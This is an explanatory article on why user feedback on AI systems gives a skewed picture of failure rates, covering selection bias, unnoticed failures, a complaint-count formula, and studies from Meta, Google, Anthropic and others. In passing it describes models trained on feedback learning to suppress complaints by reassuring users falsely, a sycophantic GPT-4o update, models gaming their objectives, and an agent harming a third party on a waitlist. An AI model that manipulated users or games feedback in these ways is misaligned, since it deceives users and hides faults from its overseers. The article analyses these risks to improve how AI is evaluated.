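# Why user complaints and ratings mislead: selection bias, silent failures and manipulation in feedback on AI systems

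## What user feedback is and what it is used to measure

User feedback on an AI system consists of its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-down, a written complaint, a heart under a message, or an annoyed second attempt at the same question. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32 of them. Those products almost always asked for negative feedback, and asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Companies want to hear about failures, and when they hear of none, they conclude, among other things, that they have told the system to do the right thing.

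### Specification and specification gap

The *specification* of an AI system is everything that defines what it should do: written behavior rules, the instructions a company gives it for a particular product, and the reward signals (numerical scores for good and bad outputs) that developers use in training. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use the word similarly broadly in *Alignment of Language Agents*, to include the reward function and even the training algorithm. A well-known example of the written part is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the document as a target and acknowledges that its models do not fully meet it, partly because training lags behind the text and can never cover every situation.

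A *specification gap* is a difference between what a specification rewards or demands and what its authors intended. Kenton and colleagues compare it to organizations rewarding one thing while hoping for another, a mistake Kerr described in 1975.

Suppose an online shop instructs its support assistant to resolve tickets quickly and scores it by how many it closes per hour. A customer writes that a parcel never came. The assistant replies with a link to the tracking page and marks the ticket as resolved. The specification rewards this, even though the customer still has neither parcel nor refund. If the assistant instead tries to arrange the refund but looks up the wrong order, the failure is due to a lack of competence, and a better rule or score might not prevent it. The two failures look much the same to the customer, so the shop can't tell from a complaint alone whether it has a specification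 gap.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges clients $0.99 for each conversation that its assistant, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution, and it includes customers who leave in frustration. Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it does not bill when Fin detects frustration and hands over to a human. Neither safeguard covers a customer who gives up quietly and buys elsewhere. The rule concerns billing rather than training, but it is based on the same assumption as the example, that a customer who leaves silently was helped.

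### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgment that a user gives on purpose. *Implicit feedback* is an opinion that the company infers from something the user did for another reason.

| Signal | Kind | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | The answer was good or bad | The user liked or disliked its tone |
| Heart or other emoji reaction | Explicit | The user enjoyed the answer | A friendly way to end the chat |
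| Star rating | Explicit | Degree of satisfaction | A verdict on the whole product |
| Written complaint or report | Explicit | Something specific went wrong | The fault lies in another part of the product |
| Follow-up that repeats, rephrases or corrects | Implicit | The answer missed the point | The user changed the request |
| Edit kept or deleted | Implicit | The suggestion was useful or useless | The user has not yet found the bug, or has changed plans |
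| Returning or leaving | Implicit | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction | Habit, or a finished task |

The line between explicit and implicit feedback is not sharp, and usage varies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls heart reactions implicit, although a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart. By the definition above, they are explicit. A user who types "that's wrong" into the chat is a harder case. The remark is deliberate, but the user makes it to get a better answer from the assistant, and the company learns of it only by searching the logs, so it usually counts as implicit.

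Search engines and recommender systems used implicit feedback, mostly clicks, long before LLM chatbots existed. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tries to extend the idea to chatbots, but points out that many chat products offer hardly anything to click on. The user's next message can serve as feedback instead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts an earlier scheme with four kinds of negative follow-up: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points it out and supplies the correction, or asks for something the answer lacked. One of its examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" In writing and coding tools, the user's edits are also implicit feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) counts heavier editing against an answer, on the assumption that people usually change an answer to repair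 it.

Implicit feedback is attractive because there is so much of it. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. It found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones, 756 cases of skimming (a new message that came too soon for the user to have read the answer), 199 complaints in the chat and 187 dismissals. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, which makes about 250 implicit signals for every explicit one.

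The drawback is that someone has to infer the feedback from what users write. When two researchers from the study by Liu and colleagues labeled the same conversations by hand, they agreed substantially on whether a message was positive feedback, negative feedback or neither (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74), and less well on the exact type (0.60). GPT-4o-mini, an older, small language model, matched the three-way labels only 55% of the time on full conversations. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, did better with sentiment analysis of messages to a coding assistant inside Google, where the automatic label agreed with the human one in 75% of sampled cases. They first had to deal with error messages that developers had pasted into the chat, which the classifier misclassified as anger.

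Some actions stay ambiguous however well a classifier performs. Hong and colleagues note that a user may share an answer out of satisfaction or to complain about it. Product design also affects feedback, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small interface changes can alter the amount and type of implicit feedback. For example, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) studies a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It reports that dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that the programmer had already ignored. Programmers may well have been happier, but the drop didn't show that the suggestions had improved, because the model was the same.

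Nam and colleagues point out that explicit and implicit feedback both record only what the user perceives. A correct answer can frustrate a user who does not understand it, and a plausible answer with a subtle error can please them.

### Three uses of the same data

Companies monitor feedback after release to find out what is going wrong. Frik and colleagues propose user feedback as one way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Before anything is changed, a person normally reads the complaint, looks at the conversation and decides whether the fault lies in the product, the model or the rules. OpenAI lists public feedback, including reports of failures in its models' behavior, among the regular reasons for revising its Model Spec, so complaints already serve as evidence about a specification.

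The standard way to decide whether to launch an update is an *A/B test*, in which a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their reactions. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes the precautions taken in a customer-support test. The experimenters randomized by customer, sent difficult cases from both groups to the same pool of human operators, and checked that the groups had looked alike before the test began.

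Randomization makes the two groups of users comparable, but it does not settle what their reactions mean, and one metric can improve while another does not. In one of the Copilot experiments, a new model and changes to the editor lowered dismissed suggestions per user by about 10%, a result that lost statistical significance once the team corrected for testing many metrics at once. The amount of suggested code that programmers accepted and kept showed no significant change, and the estimates leaned slightly downward, so there was no sign that the code had become more useful. Both kinds of metric improved in an A/B test at Cursor, another maker of coding tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Response delay also fell by 10.3%,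 so part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may be due to speed.

**Training the model.** In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score reflects what people rate highly. People cannot rate millions of outputs during training, so developers usually train a separate *reward model* to predict human ratings and use its score as the target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. It calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods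 that reward answers a program can check, but it remains the main way to teach a model qualities that are harder to check, such as tone.

RLHF traditionally relies on paid annotators, who receive sets of answers, often in pairs, with written guidelines, and must judge each item. A user arrives with a task, normally sees a single answer, and gains almost nothing by rating it. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' guidelines may not reflect what everyday users care about. They have a point, since the user knows what the request was for. But a company chooses which answers annotators rate, and it loses that control when it switches to users, who decide for themselves what to rate.

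The work of Han and colleagues at Meta shows how user reactions become a reward. They took a million examples from Meta's chatbot and labeled each response 1 if the user had put a heart on it and 0 if not. They then trained a reward model on these labels, so that for a conversation *x* and a response *y* its score estimates

*r*(*x*, *y*) ≈ P(heart | *x*, *y*).

The score was used before a launch to forecast how users would react. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The score was also used in training as one of three rewards, next to helpfulness and safety. The correlation is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but not that hearts track good answers. Han and colleagues describe the heart as a practical proxy for satisfaction.

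The same user reactions can be used for training, pre-launch testing and monitoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days because it flattered users. Thumbs ratings were part of the training reward, the A/B test before launch and the monitoring afterwards. When all three use the same ratings, the checks are not independent, and a blind spot in the ratings affects every stage. Rapid updates can also leave people little time to read the feedback. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor turns user reactions into a new version of its model as often as every five hours, with automated tests before each release.

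### From few complaints to a good specification

When users complain little, people may infer that the system does what its developers intended, and therefore that the specification must be good.

User feedback can help identify failures. OpenAI writes, "A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," and the person who needed a task done is as well placed as anyone to see that it failed. Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, so each attempt by a model to exploit its reward amounts to a bug report. That holds when users notice the problem and react in a way the company records.

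Even when every complaint is justified, a customer's silence does not reliably show that the problem was solved. If the shop's assistant closes 1,000 tickets, 200 of them unresolved, and ten of those 200 customers complain, then 190 of the 990 customers who did not complain still have an unsolved problem. That is 19%, compared with 20% of all customers. The shop learns almost nothing from the silence, because the number of complaints depends on how often failures lead to complaints as well as on how often they happen.

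The second step is also weak, because a specification can contain a gap that the present system does not exploit. For example, if an assistant's score rewards closing tickets early but the assistant has not yet discovered this, users will have no early closings to complain about. Kenton and colleagues suggest that systems may become better at gaming their objectives as they grow more capable. If so, a year with few complaints about one model is weak evidence about the next model under the same specification.

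Silence can also be interpreted in opposite ways. Intercom's billing rule counts a customer who leaves without a word as a success. Meta's reward model put every response without a heart in the same class, including those that users found excellent but did not mark. Each convention may suit its purpose, but neither measures what the user thought.

Three separate faults undermine the inference from few complaints.

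- **Selection:** the people who leave feedback, and the interactions they choose to rate, differ from the rest, so the average rating is not the average experience.
- **Silence:** many failures produce no report, because the user does not notice them or notices and says nothing.
- **Manipulation:** a model that developers train on feedback can learn to prevent complaints while the faults remain, for instance by closing the ticket with a warm and confident message that persuades the customer the refund is on its way.

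Selection bias and silent failures distort the complaint count even if the system never changes. Manipulation becomes a further problem once developers use the count to train models or choose between them, because a fault in a model may then itself cause complaints to fall.

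## How a failure becomes a complaint, and where it can be lost

A failure shows up in a complaint count only if the user notices and reports it. For *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, Best and Andreasen (1977) surveyed 2,419 people in 34 cities by telephone about 34 kinds of products and services, from groceries to car repairs. Buyers took 30.7% of the problems they noticed to the seller and did nothing about 60.3%.

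Whether buyers noticed a problem was harder to measure than whether they reported it. When the interviewer asked how a purchase could have been better, buyers named a problem with about one in six of the purchases they had called satisfactory. The survey also left out defects that buyers can hardly detect, such as poor crash protection in a car.

A failure in an AI product can go unrecorded because users don't notice it, or because they notice it but don't report it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of AI assistants for *Feedback by Design* (2026). Some accepted answers after glancing at the structure, or copied them unread when short of time. Those who spotted a fault often rephrased the request, started a new chat, switched to another assistant or finished the work themselves. Several inexperienced users did not know they could give feedback.

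### The formula

Let a *failure* be an interaction in which the system did not do what its developers intended, whatever the user thought of it. The expected number of complaints per interaction is then

*c* = *f* · *n* · *r* + (1 − *f*) · *a*

where

- *f* is the failure rate,
- *n* is the share of failures that users notice,
- *r* is the share of noticed failures that users report,
- *a* is the share of good answers that users complain about anyway.

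The first term covers complaints about failures and the second covers complaints about good answers. The reporting share *r* differs from the *response rate*, which is the share of all interactions that receive explicit feedback. The response rate was 0.6% of turns for the Google coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied. A company can calculate this rate from its logs, but it cannot calculate *r* because it does not know how many failures its users noticed.

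Suppose two versions of an assistant, A and B, each handle 10,000 conversations, with *r* = 0.04 and *a* = 0.001 for both. Version A's typical failure is a dead link, which many users discover immediately, while version B's is an invented but plausible returns policy.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate *f* | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of failures noticed *n* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failures | 2,000 | 3,000 |
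| Noticed failures | 1,000 | 600 |
| Reported failures | 40 | 24 |
| Complaints about good answers | 8 | 7 |
| **All complaints** | **48** | **31** |

B fails 50% more often than A but draws about a third fewer complaints. A manager who launches the version with fewer complaints gets 1,000 more failures per 10,000 conversations.

### Why the count does not reveal the failure rate

Solving the formula for the failure rate gives

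*f* = (*c* − *a*) / (*n* · *r* − *a*).

The company knows *c* but none of the terms on the right-hand side. With A's 48 complaints and the same *r* and *a* as before, the failure rate is about 10% if users notice every failure, 20% if they notice half, and 54% if they notice one in five. If they notice only 12%, every conversation must have failed. If *a* is instead 0.0048, all 48 complaints could concern good answers and the failure rate could be zero.

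City governments have the same problem with fallen trees and potholes. Few reports from a neighborhood can mean few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that nobody can separate the two from the reports alone if the city throws away duplicates. If the city keeps them, the first report establishes that a tree is down, and the rate of further reports indicates how readily people there report. A private chat usually has only one reader, so a failure there doesn't produce the duplicate reports this method needs.

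Epidemiologists measure each step of a similar chain separately. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people develop symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and the authorities hear of 55% of those who do. The authorities therefore hear of about 30% of infections, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections. The correction works because other studies, such as surveys of the general population, supply the percentages. An AI company would likewise need to estimate *n* and *r* from a source other than its complaints.

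A company can lower *c* by reducing any of the four quantities it depends on. The table shows system A with one quantity halved at a time.

| Halved quantity | How it might happen | Complaints | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48 | 2,000 |
| *f* | Engineers fix the faults behind half the failures | 29 | 1,000 |
| *n* | Wrong answers become more polished | 28 | 2,000 |
| *r* | The thumbs-down button moves into a menu | 28 | 2,000 |
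| *a* | The assistant explains its refusals better | 44 | 2,000 |

Halving *n* or *r* lowers complaints slightly more than halving the failure rate does, but helps nobody. A designer who tidies the screen can lower *r* by accident, and other design changes can raise it. Sharma and colleagues built an interface with six feedback aids and had 20 people use both it and ChatGPT. The participants gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. Much of this feedback was correction within the chat rather than complaints to a company, but the result suggests that the amount of feedback depends partly on the interface.

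According to the formula, complaints rise with the failure rate only when *n* · *r* is larger than *a*. With the values above, that requires users to notice more than 2.5% of failures. If a type of failure is so subtle that fewer than one user in 40 notices it, replacing good answers with such failures lowers the expected number of complaints.

### Bias and noise

Some of the error in any complaint count is due to chance. If complaints arrive independently, a count that averages 48 will typically vary by about 7 (the square root of 48) from one batch of 10,000 conversations to the next, and one that averages 31 by about 6. In about 3% of such comparisons, B would receive at least as many complaints as A. This variation is *noise*, and a larger sample makes it smaller relative to the count. Over a million conversations, A would receive about 4,800 complaints and B about 3,100, with typical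 variations of 70 and 56, so the order would practically never reverse by chance.

But the order is wrong. B looks better because its failures are harder to notice, and collecting a million conversations instead of 10,000 wouldn't change that. It would only make the company more confident that it should launch B. An error that stays the same however much data comes in is called *bias*.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which noise was a large part of the problem. In August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made some answers worse. Users complained, but at first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation. System A's numbers help explain why. Even if every affected request would otherwise have gone well and now failed, the bug would add only 1.5 complaints per 10,000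 conversations to a count that normally varies by 7. At the end of the month, another change raised the affected share to 16% in the worst hour. On the same assumptions, that would add about 30 complaints per 10,000. By then the reports were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic investigated and found three separate bugs.

### Complaints that do not fit neatly

Suppose a user asks a pharmacy's assistant for a prescription drug without a prescription. The assistant declines, as its developers intended, and the user presses thumbs-down. By the definition above, this was a good answer, so the complaint belongs to the second term of the formula. Han and colleagues at Meta found that users react poorly even to valid refusals, so such complaints are to be expected. Acting on them is dangerous because if the company makes the assistant comply, the complaints will stop but the assistant will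 be failing in a way that pleases users.

Other complaints are about good answers to questions that the user had not fully stated. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted negative follow-up messages from real conversations and had a language model judge whether each one would apply to everyone who might ask the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. As an example of one that would not, they give a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A human checked 165 of the model's judgments and agreed with 86.1% of them. People who press a button or write to the company may differ from those who complain in the chat, but it would be rash to assume that *a* is negligible.

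Price is easier to handle, provided that someone reads the complaints. Best and Andreasen ran their survey when inflation was high, and price was the buyer's only criticism in more than a third of all grocery purchases, so they counted price-only problems separately. An AI company that raises its subscription fee should do the same, or complaints about the fee will be mistaken for complaints about the model.

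Speed is a harder case, because developers often trade it against quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says users of its coding assistant complained in early 2026 that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In March, the company lowered the default amount of thinking. Users then complained that the assistant felt less intelligent, and in April the company reversed the change. Both complaints were reasonable. Whether a slow, good answer counts as a failure depends on what the developers intended, and here they had to decide that as the complaints came in.

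The formula leaves out complaints from users who were annoyed by the wait and didn't notice that the answer was also wrong. If these occur at the same rate *a*, they add one complaint to A's total and two or three to B's, so leaving them out makes little difference.

It matters much more when the failure harms someone other than the user. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analyzed 695 documented incidents in which AI systems failed the people who used or encountered them. In one, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the place. That member had no connection to the agent or its user, and so had no thumbs-down button to press. The user may not learn of such a failure, or may not mind it, so *n* · *r* can be close to zero even though somebody has noticed and is angry. Public incident records catch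 some of these failures, but they also depend on people noticing and reporting, and Wang and colleagues warn that their counts do not measure how common each failure is.

Finally, a complaint about a real failure may not be evidence of a specification gap. One of the bugs of August 2025 caused three models to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, though nothing in their rules or rewards encouraged this. Such failures count toward *f*, as do errors the model makes because a task is too hard for it. So even a company that knew its exact failure rate would not know what share of the failures a better specification could prevent.

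Different causes led to similar complaints about Claude Code in 2026. Besides the lower default, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, which made the assistant forgetful, and a new written instruction to keep its messages short hurt the quality of its code. The instruction is a clear specification gap, since Anthropic wanted fewer words but not worse programs. The bug is not a specification gap, because the code didn't follow the design, which was to delete old reasoning once, after a long pause. To users, all of this looked like one assistant getting worse in inconsistent ways, and engineers took weeks to separate the causes.

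### Can trends be trusted when levels cannot?

People who work with complaint counts can fairly reply that they watch whether the number rises or falls, and never took 48 complaints to mean 48 failures. If *n*, *r* and *a* stay constant, the change in complaints is (*n* · *r* − *a*) times the change in the failure rate. As long as *n* · *r* exceeds *a*, complaints fall when the failure rate falls, so the company doesn't need to know the constants. When A's failure rate halves and complaints fall from 48 to 29, the company correctly concludes that the assistant has improved.

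Anthropic's two investigations support this view, because user reports led the company to faults that its tests had missed. In 2025 its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, and in 2026 neither evaluations nor use by its own staff reproduced the problems at first. User reports seem to cover large, visible failures especially well. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared companies' official failure records with user reports and found reports that coincided with four of five major GitHub incidents but none for many minor ones.

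Wildlife ecologists have argued over the same question for decades, because they can count only the birds they detect. *On Indices of Population Abundance* quotes a 2001 paper by Anderson that writes the count as *c* = *pN*, where *N* is the true population and *p* is the probability of detecting an animal. Treating the count as an index of the population assumes that *p* is constant across times, places and observers. Johnson (2008), in *In Defense of Indices*, replies that methods for correcting the counts suit intensive studies of a few species but are not generally applicable to large surveys of many, so rejecting raw counts altogether would go too far. Thompson and La Sorte (2008), in *Comparison of Methods for Estimating Bird Abundance and Trends*, tested the assumption on historical bird counts and found that changes in detection could have distorted three of 12 comparisons. That is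 a decent record for raw counts, but AI systems receive software updates, which can change the share of failures that users report.

An update to a model can change *n*. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared generations of models up to GPT-4. The early models often avoided a question. The later ones gave more correct answers, but also many more wrong answers that looked sensible, and the people checking them frequently overlooked the errors. Those models are old now, but the mechanism is general. Suppose half of an assistant's 2,000 failures are non-answers, which everyone notices, and half are wrong answers, which one user in five notices. With *r* and *a* as before, the assistant gets 56 complaints. If an update turns all the non-answers into wrong answers like these, complaints drop to 24, though the number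 of failures stays the same. Style may have a similar effect, since the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

The reporting share *r* can also shift. Gibbons and colleagues note that sick people are more likely to see a doctor in years with an outbreak and heavy media coverage. Online talk that a model has become worse may similarly prompt users to report faults they would otherwise have ignored. A bad update can also lower *r*. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed stopped giving feedback once an assistant had gotten basic things wrong more than twice.

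*a* rises when an update makes a model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, because its correct behavior then annoys more people. If *a* rises from 0.001 to 0.003, system A's complaints rise by a third, from 48 to 64, with no additional failures. Even a real change in *f* can mislead. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used the earliest models for addition, because they plainly could not add, and that people start to rely on a model for such tasks only once it mostly succeeds. A more capable model can therefore receive more complaints because its users ask more of it.

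An A/B test does not solve this problem. System B would win even a perfectly run test against system A, because how visible the failures are depends on the version as well as on who uses it.

Trends are most reliable when complaints suddenly jump while the model and interface have stayed the same, as with the server bugs of 2025. People also tend to investigate a rise and find out whether it reflects a real fault or a false alarm. A fall after an update is more suspect, because it looks like success and nobody has a reason to investigate. Even a rise is hard to interpret when several things change at once. Anthropic introduced its instruction to write less on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and identified the damage only by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests.

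## Who leaves feedback

The reporting share *r* varies a great deal, although the complaint formula treats it as a single number. A few people report almost everything and most report nothing, and someone who complains about a wrong tax answer may let a bad recipe pass. *Selection bias* is the error caused when the interactions people choose to rate differ systematically from those they leave unrated. The average rating then differs from the average the company would get if every user rated every answer.

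### Three ways for a rating to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. For each interaction, let *Y* be 1 if the user would call the answer good and 0 if not. Let *R* be 1 if the user leaves a rating and 0 if not, and let *X* be what the company has on record, such as the topic or account type.

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if every interaction has the same chance of getting one:

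P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1).

If everyone rated every answer and a software fault then deleted 99% of the ratings at random, the remaining 1% would be a noisy but unbiased sample.

Ratings are *missing at random* given known traits if the chance depends only on what the company has on record:

P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*).

The name is misleading because the chance of a rating may differ greatly between groups. For example, people might rate one in 50 answers about tax and one in 500 about cooking, but be equally likely to rate good and bad answers within each topic.

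| | Cooking | Tax | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of answers that are good | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Ratings | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Positive ratings | 171 | 120 | 291 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 95% | 60% | 77% |

Tax questions make up a tenth of the traffic but more than half of the ratings, and their answers are rated lower than others, so the overall rating makes the assistant look much worse than it is. The company can correct this by weighting each topic's ratings by its share of traffic, because the ratings within each topic are accurate and it knows how many questions of each kind came in.

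Ratings are *missing not at random* if, among interactions that look the same on record, the chance of getting a rating still depends on *Y*. For example, two people with the same type of account ask the same tax question. One gets a wrong answer and presses thumbs-down, while the other gets a right answer and closes the window without rating it. Sorting interactions by topic or account type doesn't separate these two.

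The size of the resulting error follows from a simple relation. If users rate a share *s*₁ of good answers and a share *s*₀ of bad ones, then

positive ratings / negative ratings = (good answers / bad answers) × (*s*₁ / *s*₀).

Suppose an assistant gives 8,000 good answers out of 10,000. If users rate 0.5% of the good answers and 2% of the bad ones, the company receives 40 positive and 40 negative ratings, and the assistant seems to fail half the time. If the two rates are swapped, the company receives 160 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, or 94% positive. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so if the company persuaded everyone to rate ten times as often, it would get 400 ratings of each kind and the assistant would still seem to fail half the time. The company can't work out that ratio from the ratings alone, because a result of 50% positive also fits an assistant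 that is good only 20% of the time but whose satisfied users are four times as likely to rate as its dissatisfied ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat ratings of AI systems as missing not at random. They argue that people rate when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. In one deployed system they cite, 34% of answers were satisfactory according to user ratings, but 83% were according to a corrected estimate. If both figures are right, users were more than nine times as likely to leave a rating after an unsatisfactory answer as after a satisfactory one. The 83% depends on a statistical correction, however, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

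### Selection by person, topic and outcome

The cooking and tax example shows selection by topic, which companies can usually allow for because they can see what a conversation was about. In selection by outcome, people leave a rating because the answer was good or bad. Ratings are then missing not at random, and companies can't see this selection directly in any log.

When some people rate more often than others, the ratings may or may not be missing at random. If paying customers rate more often, account type may explain the whole difference, and the ratings are then missing at random. Temperament is harder to handle. A strict person may rate often and harshly whatever the answer, and a company with no record of who is strict will then see a lower average than all its users would give. Its ratings are missing not at random, even though nobody decided to rate because of a particular answer.

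A small group can supply most of the ratings. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) studied AI-written comments on more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English, who could like or dislike each comment. The researchers collected 588 ratings from 259 students. Of these, 188 students rated only one comment, and the other 71 supplied the remaining 400 ratings, or 68% of the total. Ten heavy users gave a median of 18.5 ratings. About half of all students never opened the tab with the grammar comments, so their views on those comments are missing.

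People also stop giving feedback when they stop using the product. Nam and colleagues compared two four-week periods and found that developers who stopped using Google's coding assistant in the second period had tended to write more negative messages in the first. The correlation between a developer's average sentiment and returning was weak (0.15). Where the pattern holds, though, later feedback leaves out some of the most frustrated users and comes from people whom the tool suits better.

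A change in who gives feedback can therefore look like a change in the model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had submitted with a rating. The share of them that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, but they list a change in who gave feedback among the possible explanations.

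### How few interactions get a rating

For the Google study, Nam and colleagues randomly selected 372 developers from those who had sent the company's internal coding assistant more than ten requests in nine weeks of 2025. These developers had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations, or 2%, so the response rate more than triples if one counts conversations instead of turns. No more than about 120 of the 372 developers can have rated anything, so at least two thirds never used the buttons during the nine weeks.

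An automatic sentiment classifier detected approval or frustration in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many turns as had ratings. The developers expressed these reactions to the assistant while working, but few took the extra step of pressing a rating button.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low rate for Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that answers queries with a list of papers or a report with citations. In a log of more than 250,000 queries from February to August 2025, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of these responses. Clicks on links to papers predicted whether a user would come back better than ratings did, so the researchers used clicks as their main measure of success. Clicking takes no extra effort, because users click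 on a paper in order to read it. Even this log covers only users who had agreed to share their data.

The students in the essay study rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. In all three cases, a low rate would be no great problem if people rated interactions at random. At Google, developers chose which 200 of the 36,000 turns to rate. A random sample of that size would estimate the share of good answers to within about seven percentage points, but that margin of error doesn't apply here.

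### Negative in one channel, positive in another

Feedback doesn't always lean the same way, so companies can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount. The developers at Google wrote negative follow-ups about seven times as often as positive ones. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because a correction helps the developer get a better answer, while praise usually doesn't.

In the essay study, 92% of the ratings were likes, and more than 20,000 drafts produced only 45 dislikes. The comments may have been good, or the students may have trusted corrections they could not judge. Approval doesn't guarantee quality, since Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's judgment received a thumbs-up more often than average.

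Part of the difference comes from how feedback is collected. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) argues that a feedback button attracts satisfied and dissatisfied users more than neutral ones. Asking people directly brings in some who would never have pressed the button but annoys others, which creates a different bias. The argument is plausible, but the paper reasons about these effects without measuring them.

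*Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) provides evidence that the form of the question matters. It compared written comments with satisfaction scores in two surveys of software users. People who wrote positive comments tended to give high scores, but many who gave high scores wrote negative comments. The paper attributes this to users mentioning problems in the hope that the company will fix them. A manager who reads only the comments will think these users are unhappy, but the scores alone won't show what bothers them.

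Companies also skew feedback through the options they offer. Frik and colleagues found products that accepted both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on a phone. If the company behind such a product compared web and phone users, the phone users would seem less satisfied even if they weren't. Other products offered no way to give feedback on a phone.

### Why people stay silent

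Two studies from 2026 investigated the obstacles in detail. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven worked at technology companies or academic institutions and used AI assistants for complex tasks. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked simpler questions. After inspecting 40 products, Frik and colleagues ran two smaller studies at eBay. In one, 24 staff members, from designers to lawyers, each assessed three products' feedback forms against 11 criteria. In the other, 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70 tried a prototype form in one-hour video interviews, imagining that an AI feature had gone wrong.

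Some people never find the feedback button. Frik and colleagues found products that reveal it only when the user hovers over an answer or holds a finger on it, and others that put it in a menu. When the prototype showed thumb icons directly below the answer, all 13 users noticed them, though some didn't fully understand their purpose. Icons placed on top of a generated image were easier to miss. Cooper and Zafiroglu (*Constraining Participation*, 2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and asked those who had never given feedback through its interface why they hadn't. The most common reason, given by 35% of the 78 who answered, was that they had not known about the option.

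Users who do find the feedback option must decide whether using it is worth the effort. Reporting a bad answer may improve a future model, but rephrasing the question may produce a better answer in seconds. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," and seven others described a similar habit. The forms can add to the effort. The eBay staff criticized some for their length and for having several empty text boxes in a row, and reporting a legal problem usually took the most steps.

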